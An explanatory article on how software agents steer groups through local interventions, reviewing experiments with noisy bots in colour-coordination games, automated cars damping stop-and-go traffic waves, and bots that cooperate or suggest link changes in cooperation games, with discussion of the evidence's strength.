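# How AI agents can steer groups through local interventions, and the risks of acting on a partial view

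## What does it mean to steer a group from inside it?

A steering agent is a software agent that acts in or on a group to improve a stated result for the whole group. The group may include people, other software agents, or both, such as players in an online game, drivers on a road network, or traders in a market. The agent usually cannot give orders, so it changes something small, such as which two members meet or what one of them learns, and the effect spreads as members react to one another.

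A collective outcome is a result measured for the whole group, such as total earnings, the share of members who cooperate or the flow of traffic. A local intervention is an action that acts directly on only a few members, or the links between them. Any effect on other people is a spillover. Steering relies on spillovers, because without them an agent that acted on three people could affect only those three. An agent has partial observation when it sees only some of the members, links or actions of the group it affects.

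Steering a group from inside means that the agent takes part as one of its members. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, call this "immersive control" and contrast it with traditional control theory, which often assumes that the parts of a network have little or no will of their own. But a person offered a new contact can decline it, or accept and then behave differently towards everyone else. A planner, meaning an algorithm that recommends changes or allocates resources from outside the group, faces the same difficulty.

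Making each member more capable may not remove the need to steer the group. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that agents can each pursue their own objectives competently and still produce inefficient, biased or unstable results together. Its example is a prediction market, where traders bet on future events so that the price sums up what they know. If the traders follow the earliest bets and suppress minority views, the price mostly reflects the views of whoever bet first.

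Much of the work describes groups as networks. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) defines a network as a set of nodes (here, the members) joined by edges (the links or ties between them). Two members who share a link are neighbours. A member's degree is their number of links, and a member with very many links is a hub.

### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

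The kind of help that is useful to a group depends on how it is failing. In a coordination problem, the members want the same result but fail to fit their actions together. Drivers, for example, hardly care which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017) uses a laboratory version of this problem, a game in which players must end up with colours different from their neighbours'. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all members pay to benefit others (cooperate), but each member gains by keeping the money and still taking the benefits others provide (defect).

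Better information can solve a coordination problem, since nobody has a reason to resist the solution once they see it. It may not help with a social dilemma, where even a perfectly informed member gains by defecting. Many real situations contain some of both. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places situations on a range from pure common interest, through mixed motives, to pure conflict, where cooperation is impossible. It notes that two players with two actions each can face 144 distinct games, counting only differences in how each player ranks the outcomes, and that nearly all of these games contain some common interest. The count doesn't show how often people face each game.

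The main network experiments use a simple social dilemma. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) put people in groups of 16 and gave each player one dollar. In every round, a player chose either to cooperate with all neighbours or to defect against all of them. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents, while defecting cost and gave nothing. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) used the same amounts. The data in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* come from an earlier game with the same ratio, in which players paid 50 points to give 100.

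Take a player with k neighbours, of whom m cooperate. In that round the player earns:

- by cooperating, 0.10m − 0.05k
- by defecting, 0.10m

With four neighbours who all cooperate, a cooperator nets 0.20 and a defector 0.40. The gap is 0.05k whatever the neighbours do, so defecting always yields more within a single round, although everyone gets nothing if they all defect.

Sixteen cooperators, each with four neighbours, earn a total of 3.20 a round. If one defects, that player gains 0.20 but each of the four neighbours loses 0.10, so the group's total falls to 3.00. Under the formula, a cooperator loses money whenever fewer than half of its neighbours cooperate, which makes cooperation fragile in a group that includes defectors. A cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour out of four, for example, loses 0.10 a round.

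The situation isn't hopeless, because the game repeats. Shirado and Christakis ran 30 rounds without telling players when the game would end, and occasionally gave players the chance to make or break links (tie rewiring). A defector's neighbours may therefore break their links or start defecting too. The number of links also affects the temptation to defect. A player with ten neighbours saves 0.50 a round by defecting, while a player with two saves only 0.10, so an agent that changes the links changes the incentives without changing any prices.

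### Where the question came from

Network scientists have long studied how the pattern of links in a group affects what it can do, and one lesson is that no single pattern suits every problem. Hemmatian and colleagues review evidence that densely linked groups do best on easy problems, because good solutions spread quickly, while sparser groups do better on hard ones, because people keep trying different approaches for longer.

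Computer scientists came to the question through multi-agent learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. When several programs learn side by side, each one's surroundings keep changing because the others are learning too. Much of this learning happens in simulation, a computer model of the group in which a program can play thousands of games. McKee and colleagues trained their planner this way because as much trial and error with real people would take far too long.

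Dafoe and colleagues brought these strands together in 2020 under the name Cooperative AI. They wanted AI researchers to work on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, taking the preferences of those involved as given. They also thought the field paid too much attention to pure conflict, such as chess, go or two-player poker. About 10–15% of machine learning and reinforcement learning papers' citations to multi-agent research were to work of this kind, compared with 2% for economics. These figures are rough because they sorted the papers by keywords. They distinguished the perspective of an individual trying to cooperate well from that of a planner looking after a population, who must ask "what nudges and structures would steer these emergent equilibria in desirable directions". An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by being the only one to change.

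Five years later, *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) described two research communities that still worked mostly separately. Complex systems scientists tend to use simple models and want to understand cooperation before improving it. Researchers in multi-agent learning tend to start by improving it, in large simulations that take a lot of computing power and are hard to interpret. The paper proposed joining the two, and listed cooperation in large groups of varied, intelligent members among the open problems. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation offered up to 10 million dollars for research on large populations of interacting AI agents, including how such networks fail or become volatile (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*).

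### The design problem

A little notation helps to keep the parts of the problem separate. Time runs in steps, t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each step the group is in some state sₜ, the members make their choices xₜ, and the steering agent takes an action aₜ. Then:

- sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, xₜ, aₜ): the next state depends on the present one, on what the members choose and on what the agent does
- oₜ = O(sₜ): the agent's observation shows part of the state
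- aₜ directly touches only the members in R, a part of the group
- W(sₜ) is the welfare measure, and the agent tries to make its average over time as high as possible, using only what it has observed so far

In the game above, the state is the list of who is linked to whom and what each player last chose. Sixteen players form 120 pairs, each linked or not, and each player has either cooperated or defected, so there are 2¹³⁶ possible states, or nearly 10⁴¹. Even so, the list leaves out what players remember and intend, so a player who defected once as an experiment looks the same as one who has given up on the group.

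The members' choices and the rule F are hard to predict because people react to one another and to the agent. The agent's estimate of these responses is its group model. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) formalizes the case where the agent does not know how members learn. It assumes that the true learning rule is in a given set of candidates, and searches for a strategy that does well on average across the set. The strategy may depend on the whole history, since past reactions are evidence about which candidate is right. This formulation is useful, but it simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent knows the game and its own goal exactly.

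O and R are limits on access. An agent may see little because a platform keeps data private or nobody records who talks to whom. It may reach few members because contact costs money, because it lacks permission, or because people ignore it.

W is hard to obtain for a different reason. Someone has to choose it, because no amount of data can determine it. According to Barfuss and colleagues, complex systems scientists typically judge a result by the level of cooperation, and multi-agent learning researchers by total social welfare. These measures can differ in the payoff example. Each act of cooperation adds 0.05 for every neighbour the cooperator has, so a group's earnings depend on both how many members cooperate and how many links those cooperators have. A group that cut nearly all its links could reach full cooperation and earn almost nothing.

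### What the agent can change

The agent has five levers: its own behaviour, links, incentives, information, and the choice of whom to reach first.

An early example of steering by behaviour alone comes from a model of flocking birds, in which each bird repeatedly sets its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours'. In *Soft Control on Collective Behavior of a Group of Autonomous Agents*, Han, Li and Guo (2010) added one bird that they controlled, called a shill, which the others treated as an ordinary bird. The researchers proved that they could turn the whole flock to a heading of their choice by giving the shill a suitable course. The proof does not carry over to a social dilemma, because the birds in the model have no motive to resist.

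An agent can also try to change the links between group members. Shirado and Christakis let their bots offer a human neighbour the chance to make or break a tie with someone else in the group, and the human decided whether to accept.

Incentives change the payoff of a choice. *Deep mechanism design* discusses fishing grounds that stay productive only if everyone limits their catch, where a planner might reward restraint or penalise overfishing. In the payoff example, a player with four neighbours needs a bonus of more than 0.20 a round before cooperating pays better than defecting. Paying 0.20 to all sixteen players comes to 3.20, the total they earn from full cooperation. A fine of the same size costs nothing once nobody defects, but the agent needs the authority to collect it.

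The information lever covers what members know about the world and about each other. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025), a mediator combines payments with public signals about facts that the players cannot observe. In the prediction market, the platform could delay showing traders the total of everyone's bets, so that more of them act on their own knowledge. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) gives a reason to withhold information: agents who see more of what others do tend to copy it more. This copying spreads good behaviour faster when private and collective interests agree, but it spreads free-riding when they conflict.

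Finally, an agent with a limited budget must choose which members of the group to start with, called seeds. A health programme that can train only ten people in a town, for example, has to pick the ten in the hope that they will pass on what they learn. Fu and colleagues describe the choice of positions as "highly nontrivial" and leave it for further work, though hubs are the obvious candidates because they have the most neighbours.

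### Seeing and reaching

How much of a group an agent can see does not determine how much of it the agent can influence. Han and colleagues' shill has up-to-date information about the other birds but influences only those near it. *Stochastic Broadcast Control of Multi-Agent Swarms* (2016) describes the reverse arrangement, in which a control signal reaches randomly selected members, who become temporary leaders without any up-to-date information about the rest. McKee and colleagues' planner sees the whole network and can recommend a change to any link, but cannot enforce it.

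| Arrangement | What it sees | What it can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Shill in a flock | The current state of the other birds | Only the birds near it |
| Broadcast to a swarm | No running information about other members | Whichever members happen to receive the signal |
| Planner that recommends links | Every link and every player's latest choice | Any link, if the players accept |
| Bots that offer links | Their own neighbourhood | Their own neighbours, who may decline |

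An agent inside a group may lack information or reach, and the two problems need different remedies. Better data helps an agent that cannot tell which members need attention, but not one that knows and cannot reach them. Wider reach without better information can be dangerous, because the agent then repeats the same mistake on more people. Shirado and Christakis deliberately limited both, giving their bots no overview of the group and no special authority, partly so that the results would also help show what an ordinary human member could achieve from the same position.

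## Can a few agents improve a group just by how they behave?

The simplest thing a steering agent can change is its own behaviour. This needs no budget or authority, and nobody has to accept an offer. Researchers found that a few well-designed agents helped in a colour-matching game and in road traffic. In a game where people pay into a common pot, however, a bot's behaviour made little visible difference to what people paid.

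### The colour-matching game

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people online and arranged them in 230 networks of 20 nodes. Each person controlled one node and could turn it green, orange or purple at any time. The group succeeded once no two neighbours had the same colour. Everyone received $2 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to $3 that shrank over time and reached zero after five minutes. Nobody could earn more by doing better than a neighbour, so this was a pure coordination problem.

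Players saw only their own colour and their neighbours' colours. Each network could be solved with three colours but no fewer. Every network had at least six solutions and some had thousands, up to 13,824, so some groups faced a much harder puzzle than others.

Thirty of the groups consisted only of people, and 20 of these finished in time. Gächter (2017) explains in *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, a commentary on the experiment, that the other ten got stuck in conflicts that no player could resolve alone.

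A group can get stuck even when every player acts sensibly. Suppose six players form two triangles. Ana, Bo and Cleo are all neighbours of one another, as are Dev, Eve and Finn, and Ana is also linked to Dev. Ana and Dev are green, Bo and Eve are orange, and Cleo and Finn are purple. The only conflict is between Ana and Dev, but Ana has one neighbour of each colour, so she will clash with somebody whatever she picks. Dev is in the same position. The other four have no conflicts, so they have no reason to change colour.

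Ana can get the group unstuck with a move that looks pointless because it still leaves one conflict. If she turns orange, she stops clashing with Dev but starts clashing with Bo. Bo's neighbours are now orange and purple, so Bo can turn green, which solves the puzzle.

The stuck position is a local minimum, where conflicts remain but no single move reduces their number. Escaping it sometimes requires a move that temporarily adds conflicts. Consistent with this, groups in the human-only games did best when their best-connected members occasionally chose a colour that looked wrong, and worse when those members did so often or almost never.

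### Adding bots that make mistakes

Shirado and Christakis then ran 180 sessions in which they replaced three people with bots, without telling the players. Each bot reconsidered its colour every 1.5 seconds, about as fast as a person reacts. It switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, or kept its own if no other colour was less common. The researchers also gave the bots noise, a fixed 0%, 10% or 30% chance of ignoring this rule and picking one of the three colours at random. The bots sat at the three best-connected nodes, the three least-connected nodes, or three nodes chosen at random. Combining the three noise levels with the three placements gave nine treatments of 20 sessions each.

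The table gives the number of sessions solved out of 20 and the median time, counting an unsolved session as 300 seconds. The human-only groups solved 20 of 30 sessions, with a median time of 232.4 seconds.

| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected nodes | 12 solved, 170.6 s | 17 solved, 103.1 s | 10 solved, 298.1 s |
| Random nodes | 9 solved, 300.0 s | 11 solved, 269.1 s | 10 solved, 297.3 s |
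| Least-connected nodes | 10 solved, 267.2 s | 13 solved, 159.3 s | 14 solved, 70.6 s |

Groups with bots did significantly better than groups of people alone only when the bots had 10% noise and were placed at the best-connected nodes. These bots cut the median solution time by 55.6%. They helped most in networks with few solutions, which makes sense because a group is less likely to find one by chance.

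Bots without noise failed because they always made the locally sensible choice. When placed at the hubs, they reduced the number of conflicts but made the unresolvable ones last longer. They also made the people around them less likely to try an odd colour, so the whole group got stuck. In the triangles, a noiseless bot in Ana's place would stay green until time ran out.

Bots with 30% noise had the opposite problem, breaking up stuck positions but constantly creating new conflicts, even in parts of the network that were already fine. Together, three bots make an unprompted change about every 7.5 seconds with 10% noise and every 2.5 seconds with 30% noise, not counting the third of random picks that land on a bot's existing colour. In a pilot test, people took about 1.6 seconds to click a matching colour, so with 30% noise they may have had barely enough time to adjust to one change before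 the next.

### How the effect spread

A bot at a hub typically had six or more neighbours, but with 10% noise at the hubs, unresolvable conflicts also became shorter on links between people who had no bot as a neighbour. Shirado and Christakis estimated how often people added conflicts they could have avoided. In human-only groups the rate was about 4%. The slightly noisy bots raised it among well-connected people and lowered it among people at the edge. Having the centre experiment more while the edge stays steady is useful because a change at the centre gives many others a chance to fix their own conflicts.

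Players were less satisfied when the bots next to them were noisier, and they preferred the noiseless bots, which didn't help. An operator that tuned such bots by user ratings might therefore remove the noise that made them useful.

The researchers also compared the bots with an intervention that required knowledge of the whole network. In another 20 sessions, they fixed the colours of the three best-connected nodes to match a solution they had worked out in advance. These groups solved the puzzle in 18 of 20 sessions, which was not significantly different from the 17 of 20 with slightly noisy bots. Fixing colours without knowing the whole network is risky. In simulations, fixing three nodes to random colours made the puzzle impossible 62% of the time. A noisy bot doesn't need that knowledge because it soon abandons a bad choice.

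The bots' help doesn't seem to have depended on secrecy. Another 340 people played on the same 20 networks with the same slightly noisy bots at the hubs, but this time a label showed which neighbours were bots. Solving took longer (about 153 seconds against 103). The difference was not statistically significant, but with 20 sessions on each side, the test could easily have missed a moderate slowdown. Players reacted to the labels differently. One concentrated on the human neighbours, assuming the bots knew what they were doing, while another kept changing colour to give the bots room to solve their other conflicts.

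### How strong is the evidence?

The main weakness is that testing nine treatments gives nine chances for a lucky result. The successful treatment's P value was 0.015, meaning that if the bots made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. A strict correction for nine comparisons requires a value below about 0.006, so the result falls short. Adjusting for the number of solutions each network had lowers the P value to 0.005, which just passes. There was also evidence from an overall test that the groups did not all perform alike (P = 0.024).

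The evidence is mainly the difference in speed. Solving 17 of 20 rather than 20 of 30 is encouraging, but that difference alone would not be significant (P is about 0.2). Median times can also mislead. Sessions with the noisiest bots at the edge of the network had the fastest median in the table, with half finishing within about 71 seconds, but six never finished. Over the full five minutes, those groups were not significantly faster than people alone.

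In seven of the nine treatments, groups with bots solved a smaller share of games than human-only groups did. None of these deficits was clear enough to prove harm, but they suggest that adding bots to a group is not a safe default. A little noise at the hubs, however, probably does help with hard puzzles of this kind. Replicating only this treatment, with many more groups, would be more useful than testing another nine treatments.

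### Why traffic jams appear from nowhere

Dense traffic also shows how sensible individual behaviour can produce a bad collective result. It is sensible to brake when the car ahead slows down. But if each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front, a small dip in speed grows as it passes backwards, until cars far behind stop. This is called a stop-and-go wave, or phantom jam. If every driver exaggerated the dip by 10%, for example, a slowdown of 1 km/h would become almost 7 km/h after 20 cars and more than 17 km/h after 30.

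Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, reviews simple models that reproduce this. A typical one combines two habits:

acceleration = b[V(s) − v] + a·Δv / s^γ

Here v is the driver's speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and Δv is how much faster that car is going. V(s) is the speed the driver prefers at that gap, and a, b and γ are constants that describe how drivers react. The first term moves the driver's speed towards V(s), and the second moves it towards the speed of the car ahead.

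Cars take time to change speed. When the car ahead slows, the gap keeps shrinking while the driver reacts, so the driver has to drop below the leader's speed to reopen it. The next driver then has to respond to a larger drop in speed. This hardly matters on an open road, where V(s) is close to the maximum speed whether the gap is large or very large, but in dense traffic a small change in the gap changes the preferred speed a lot. Piccoli's simulation of 22 cars on a ring produced lasting waves without any accident, junction or lane change.

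A controlled car can damp the wave by driving at roughly the average speed of the traffic, letting the gap ahead grow when the leader speeds up and shrink when the leader brakes. It covers the same distance in the same time, but the driver behind now follows a steady car. Automation alone does not achieve this. Studies reviewed in *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) found that ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or gap, can amplify waves.

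### One controlled car on a ring

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long. People drove all the cars normally until a stop-and-go wave formed, and then one car changed how it drove. The researchers ran each control method once and compared the period when the wave appeared with the best period under control.

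| How the car was driven | Spread of speeds | Fuel use | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically, at a target speed from an outside observer | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| By a trained person, at a target speed from an outside observer | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| Automatically, using only the car's own measurements | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

In the most successful run, across all the cars on the track, fuel use fell from 24.6 to 14.1 litres per 100 km and hard braking fell from 8.58 to 0.12 events per car per kilometre. The trained human driver also did well, so the method does not require a machine.

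The effect depended on the controlled car's target speed. At 7.5 metres per second, the car matched the traffic and the wave faded. When the researchers raised the target to 8.0, the car was faster than the traffic around it and had to keep slowing down, so a wave returned. The wave weakened again when they lowered the target to 7.5. These changes within a single run are better evidence of cause and effect than the before-and-after percentages.

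The self-contained controller had no observer to choose its target, so it estimated the average speed of traffic from its own speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. It removed the original wave but had to damp another that appeared later. This run suggests that wider information is helpful but not essential, though one run per method is too few to show how much it helps.

The savings may be overstated. Choosing the best period for each method makes it look as good as possible. The researchers told drivers to close any gap that opened, so that they would not smooth the traffic themselves, and ordinary drivers may leave more room. The gain in traffic flow is especially doubtful because, in the most successful run, flow was highest (2,133 cars an hour) in the final period, after the researchers had switched the controller off. The experiment also used a single-lane ring, where nobody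 could move into the gap in front of the controlled car. Stern and colleagues acknowledged that on a motorway, large gaps could encourage lane changes and make the method less effective.

### A hundred cars on a motorway

In November 2022, a consortium called CIRCLES tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, where more than 150,000 vehicles pass each day. It used 100 cars, which made up more than 2% of the traffic around them, according to the project's report, *CIRCLES*. The consortium aimed to cut fuel use for all vehicles, including those it did not control.

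*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers. A central planner estimated conditions along the road and sent each car a suggested speed. A controller in the car then combined the suggestion with what the car could detect. On 97 of the 100 cars, the controller was a program trained by reinforcement learning that electronically pressed the car's cruise control buttons while a person stayed at the wheel.

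Both layers had poor information about the traffic. The commercial traffic data reached the planner about three minutes late, averaged over all lanes and over stretches of roughly half a mile. A car doing 30 miles an hour covers a mile and a half in three minutes, so the planner also used reports that the project's own cars sent every second. The learned controller received the car's speed, its cruise settings, the suggested speed and whether a vehicle was within about 80 metres, but not the exact distance to that vehicle. For safety, the system limited each requested speed to between 15 miles an hour below and 5 above the car's recent speed, and relied on the manufacturer's cruise control to keep a safe distance.

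The training reward penalized the average fuel use of all the simulated cars, so the controller was rewarded for driving in ways that saved other drivers fuel. It also penalized sharp acceleration, straying from the suggested speed, and gaps that were too small or too large. The simulator replayed 8.8 hours of speeds recorded on the same motorway. The controlled car followed the recorded driver, and simulated drivers followed behind. The simulator had only one lane, so the training didn't include cars cutting in.

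### Did the surrounding traffic benefit?

A single agent improved a group in the best-documented case, but that case is one car passing through one traffic wave. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analysed a Toyota running a controller designed by hand from a mathematical model of traffic. Roadside cameras tracked every vehicle around the car during the morning rush hour of 16 November. The variance of speed (the square of the standard deviation) was 19.6 m²/s² over the 1,400 metres ahead of the car and 9.4 m²/s² over the 400 metres behind it, a drop of 52%.

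A fairer comparison uses equal distances ahead of and behind the car. The variance was 66% lower behind the car over 400 metres, 46% lower over 800 metres and 10% lower over 1,200 metres, but 5% higher over 1,400 metres. The car did reduce the variance, but only locally, and human driving soon began to rebuild the wave. The paper's introduction gives a 50% reduction over 1,400 metres, which doesn't match its own table.

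This is still an impressive result for one car on a four-lane road. The wave passed undamped through a lane with no controlled car, which makes it less likely that the wave was dying out on its own. But one wave isn't enough to tell how often the method works, and the results cover speed but not fuel use.

The test also showed how a controller can go wrong when it has only a local view. When the radar lost the car ahead, the controller could underestimate the speed of the traffic and slow down. The gap then grew too large for the radar to detect that car again, so the controller kept underestimating the speed. Hayat and colleagues fixed this by making the controller gradually assume a larger gap whenever the signal was missing, which let the car speed up and catch up.

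The evidence on the full fleet is thinner. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that the learned controller smoothed traffic in both simulation and deployment. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a second-hand summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, says the field tests "suggest" energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars, and "suggest" is about the right level of confidence. The figure also covers only traffic near those cars, not the whole motorway. The most convincing test would switch the fleet on and off at random over many comparable mornings. The November test lasted a week, and the team designed it so that they could choose each day's controller using the previous day's data, which is sensible engineering but makes the days harder to compare.

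A more recent study of the same road, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), estimates how much pollution smoothing the waves could prevent, using more than 500,000 vehicle paths that the cameras recorded in 2024. This estimate can show whether the waves are worth removing, but not whether a few controlled cars would remove them.

### When cooperation costs money

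A group that pays into a common pot is a harder case. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied groups of three people and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to pay in. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each token paid in returned 0.375 tokens to the player who paid it, a loss of 0.625. Yet if all four paid in everything, each finished the round with 150 tokens instead of 100.

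Some bots always contributed everything, some contributed nothing, and some matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. The researchers expected the generous bots to raise people's contributions and the free-riding bots to lower them. They also varied whether the players believed the fourth member was a person or an AI.

Neither the bot's strategy nor its label clearly changed how much people contributed. Among the 236 people in the final sample, contributions began at around 40–50 tokens and fell to about 30–40, whichever bot they played with. In the statistical model, people with a free-riding bot contributed an estimated 1.1 tokens more than people with a generous one (95% confidence interval from 4.5 fewer to 6.7 more). People with a bot that matched the average contributed an estimated 2.8 fewer than those with the generous bot (8.2 fewer to 2.6 more). Large effects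 look unlikely, but a shift of a few tokens in either direction remains possible.

The model may miss some of a generous bot's influence because it holds constant what the other players contributed in the previous round, which is the most obvious route for that influence. The plain averages, which don't make this adjustment, also largely overlapped. The model also treats people in the same group as independent, although they reacted to the same pot for ten rounds. The 236 people made up only about 80 groups, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers formally tested whether contributions were equivalent, to within 5 tokens, only for the label and not for the strategy.

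The generous bot did help people directly, because its 100 tokens gave each person 37.5 tokens a round that a free-riding bot would not have provided. This subsidy lasts only as long as the bot keeps contributing. The slightly noisy bots in the colour game achieved more, because they also changed how people played with one another.

### Why the results differ

The most plausible explanation is incentives. A steering agent that uses only its own behaviour depends on the others to respond in a useful way, and in the colour game and on the road, the useful response was also convenient for the person making it. When a bot's random choice freed a colour, a neighbour with a conflict wanted to take it. When the controlled car drove steadily, the driver behind had no reason to brake. Neither response required people to become more generous. In the common-pot game, however, a person who saw a large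 pot still saved 0.625 on every token held back, so the bot's good example did not reduce the temptation to hold tokens back.

Traffic fits this explanation less well than the colour game. All drivers benefit from smoother traffic, but each may also gain by moving into the space that a controlled car leaves open. Drivers on the ring couldn't do this because it had only one lane. On the motorway they could, and the effect still reached several hundred metres, which suggests that the method can work despite some conflict of interest.

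Besides incentives, the studies differed in how directly people encountered the bot's behaviour. In the colour game, neighbours could see each bot's choices, and the successful bots sat at hubs. On the road, the driver behind had little choice but to respond to the controlled car. In the common-pot game, people saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell whether one member had been generous or all of them moderately so. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that this made the bot's behaviour hard to separate from that of the two other people. Hidden contributions may therefore explain their result as much as selfish incentives do. The rewiring study in the next section also included always-cooperating and tit-for-tat bots, but in a different kind of social dilemma.

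To help separate these explanations, Gächter suggested paying players for solving their own local problem as well as the group's. He compared the colour game with two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who tries for the stag without the other gets nothing, so both may settle for rabbits. Players in the colour game took no such private risk when they tried an odd colour. If the network and what players could see stayed the same, but the noisy bots stopped helping once people had local earnings to protect, incentives would be the likely cause.

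## Is it better to separate free-riders or to connect them with cooperators?

A steering agent that can change links can help cooperators leave defectors, or it can introduce defectors to cooperators in the hope of changing the defectors' behaviour. Two research teams tested these ideas in nearly the same game and came to opposite conclusions. Shirado and Christakis found that cooperation rose when bots helped people cut links with defectors, and collapsed when bots only introduced people to cooperators. McKee and colleagues trained a planner that outperformed a separation rule, and they described it as taking an encouraging approach to defectors.

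The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the planner recommended cutting links with defectors about twice as often as making them. Together, the experiments suggest that a group does best when defectors have only a few links and those links lead to cooperators.

### Why changing links can help

Changing who is connected to whom became a way to intervene in groups because people already do it well without an agent. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that cooperation failed when players could rarely update their ties and stayed high when they could do so often. Players tended to cut ties with defectors and form them with cooperators, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

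Giving people too many chances to change their links can reduce cooperation, as can giving them too few. In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 1,529 people in 90 groups, varying the share of pairs that could change their link each round from none to all. Cooperation held up best at 70%. When chances were rare, people accepted almost any link, including links to defectors. When every pair could change every round, cooperators cut their links with defectors, but the defectors kept restoring them because either person could make a link without the other's agreement. Some cooperators then gave up and defected too.

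Leaving also has to separate players from defectors without separating them from cooperators. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people could move around a grid instead of choosing their links, and this had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because the cooperators at the edge stopped tolerating the defectors next to them. A likely reason that moving didn't help in the way choosing links does is that a player who moves away from a defector may also leave cooperators behind, while a player who cuts one link keeps the rest.

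### Bots that offer to make or break links

Shirado and Christakis recruited 1,024 people for 64 groups of 16, eight per condition. Players started with an average of 4.4 human neighbours. In every round, the software picked about six of a group's 120 pairs at random and let one member of each pair make or break their link. That player could see whether the other had just cooperated.

In most conditions, each player also had a link to one bot, and almost all the bots always cooperated. Some bots did nothing else. Others gave their human neighbour one extra offer per round, which added 16 offers to the usual six. The conditions differed in what these bots offered:

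| Condition | What each bot offered its neighbour | Cooperating at the start | Cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | Nothing | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random offers | To make or break a link with a random player | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Offers to connect | To link to someone who had just cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offers to cut | To drop someone who had just defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that always cooperated but made no offers did not stop cooperation from declining. Neither did tit-for-tat bots, which began by cooperating and then copied their neighbour's last choice. Shirado and Christakis estimate that the odds of a person cooperating fell by about 12% a round with either kind of bot, compared with about 13% with no bots. When bots offered to cut ties, the odds rose by about 9% a round.

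The bots that offered connections probably neither helped nor harmed cooperation. Their groups ended at 31.7% cooperation, close to the 36.4% in groups with no bots, and cooperation declined at about the same rate. But these bots did much worse than bots that made random offers, probably because some random offers gave people a chance to leave a defector.

### Why introductions failed

This may be because, in the same data, people were more likely to cooperate when they had fewer neighbours and when a larger share of those neighbours cooperated. Suppose a defector with four neighbours, two of them cooperators, links to a cooperator whose four neighbours all cooperate. The defector's share of cooperating neighbours rises from 50% to 60%, but cooperating now costs 0.25 a round instead of 0.20. In Shirado and Christakis's estimates, these two effects nearly cancel out, so the defector is about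 as likely to defect as before. The cooperator's share falls from 100% to 80% and their costs also rise, so they become less likely to cooperate.

Zhu (2026) explains the failure the same way in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*: linking a defector to a cooperator usually harms the cooperator more than it helps the defector.

Cutting the link between a cooperator and a defector makes the cooperator more likely to keep cooperating and hardly changes the defector's behaviour. If two defectors cut their link, both become more likely to cooperate.

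The rules also let the player who received an offer decide alone, so a defector could link to a cooperator without the cooperator's consent. In the similar game that Zhu re-analysed, defectors accepted about 87% of chances to link to a cooperator, while cooperators accepted only about a fifth of chances to link to a defector. The connecting bots therefore probably created many links that the cooperators would have refused.

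Offers to cut links initially reduced the number of links, which limited how much cooperators could give one another. By the last round, the number of links had recovered to about the level in groups without bots. Cooperators came to earn more than defectors only under this type of offer.

### Visible bots and a single bot

The offers to cut ties worked without deception. Cooperation also rose in another eight groups, where the researchers told players which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. The researchers did not repeat the other strategies with visible bots.

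They also tested whether one bot was enough. It had five links, about as many as an average player, always cooperated, and followed a more selective rule:

- If a neighbour had just defected, the bot dropped that neighbour and linked to a cooperator instead.
- If a neighbour had cooperated but was linked to a defector, the bot offered the neighbour a chance to cut that link.
- If a neighbour and everyone around them had cooperated, the bot offered a link to another cooperator.

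Cooperation was higher than in the groups without bots (P < 0.001). Later in the game, more than half of the single bot's interventions were introductions. It introduced only cooperators who were already surrounded by cooperators, while the bots that had failed using introductions alone introduced anyone, including defectors. Shirado and Christakis describe this as the same strategy, now succeeding because the bot adapted it to the situation, but the result doesn't show that connecting defectors works if the agent waits for the right moment.

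### A planner that learned its own strategy

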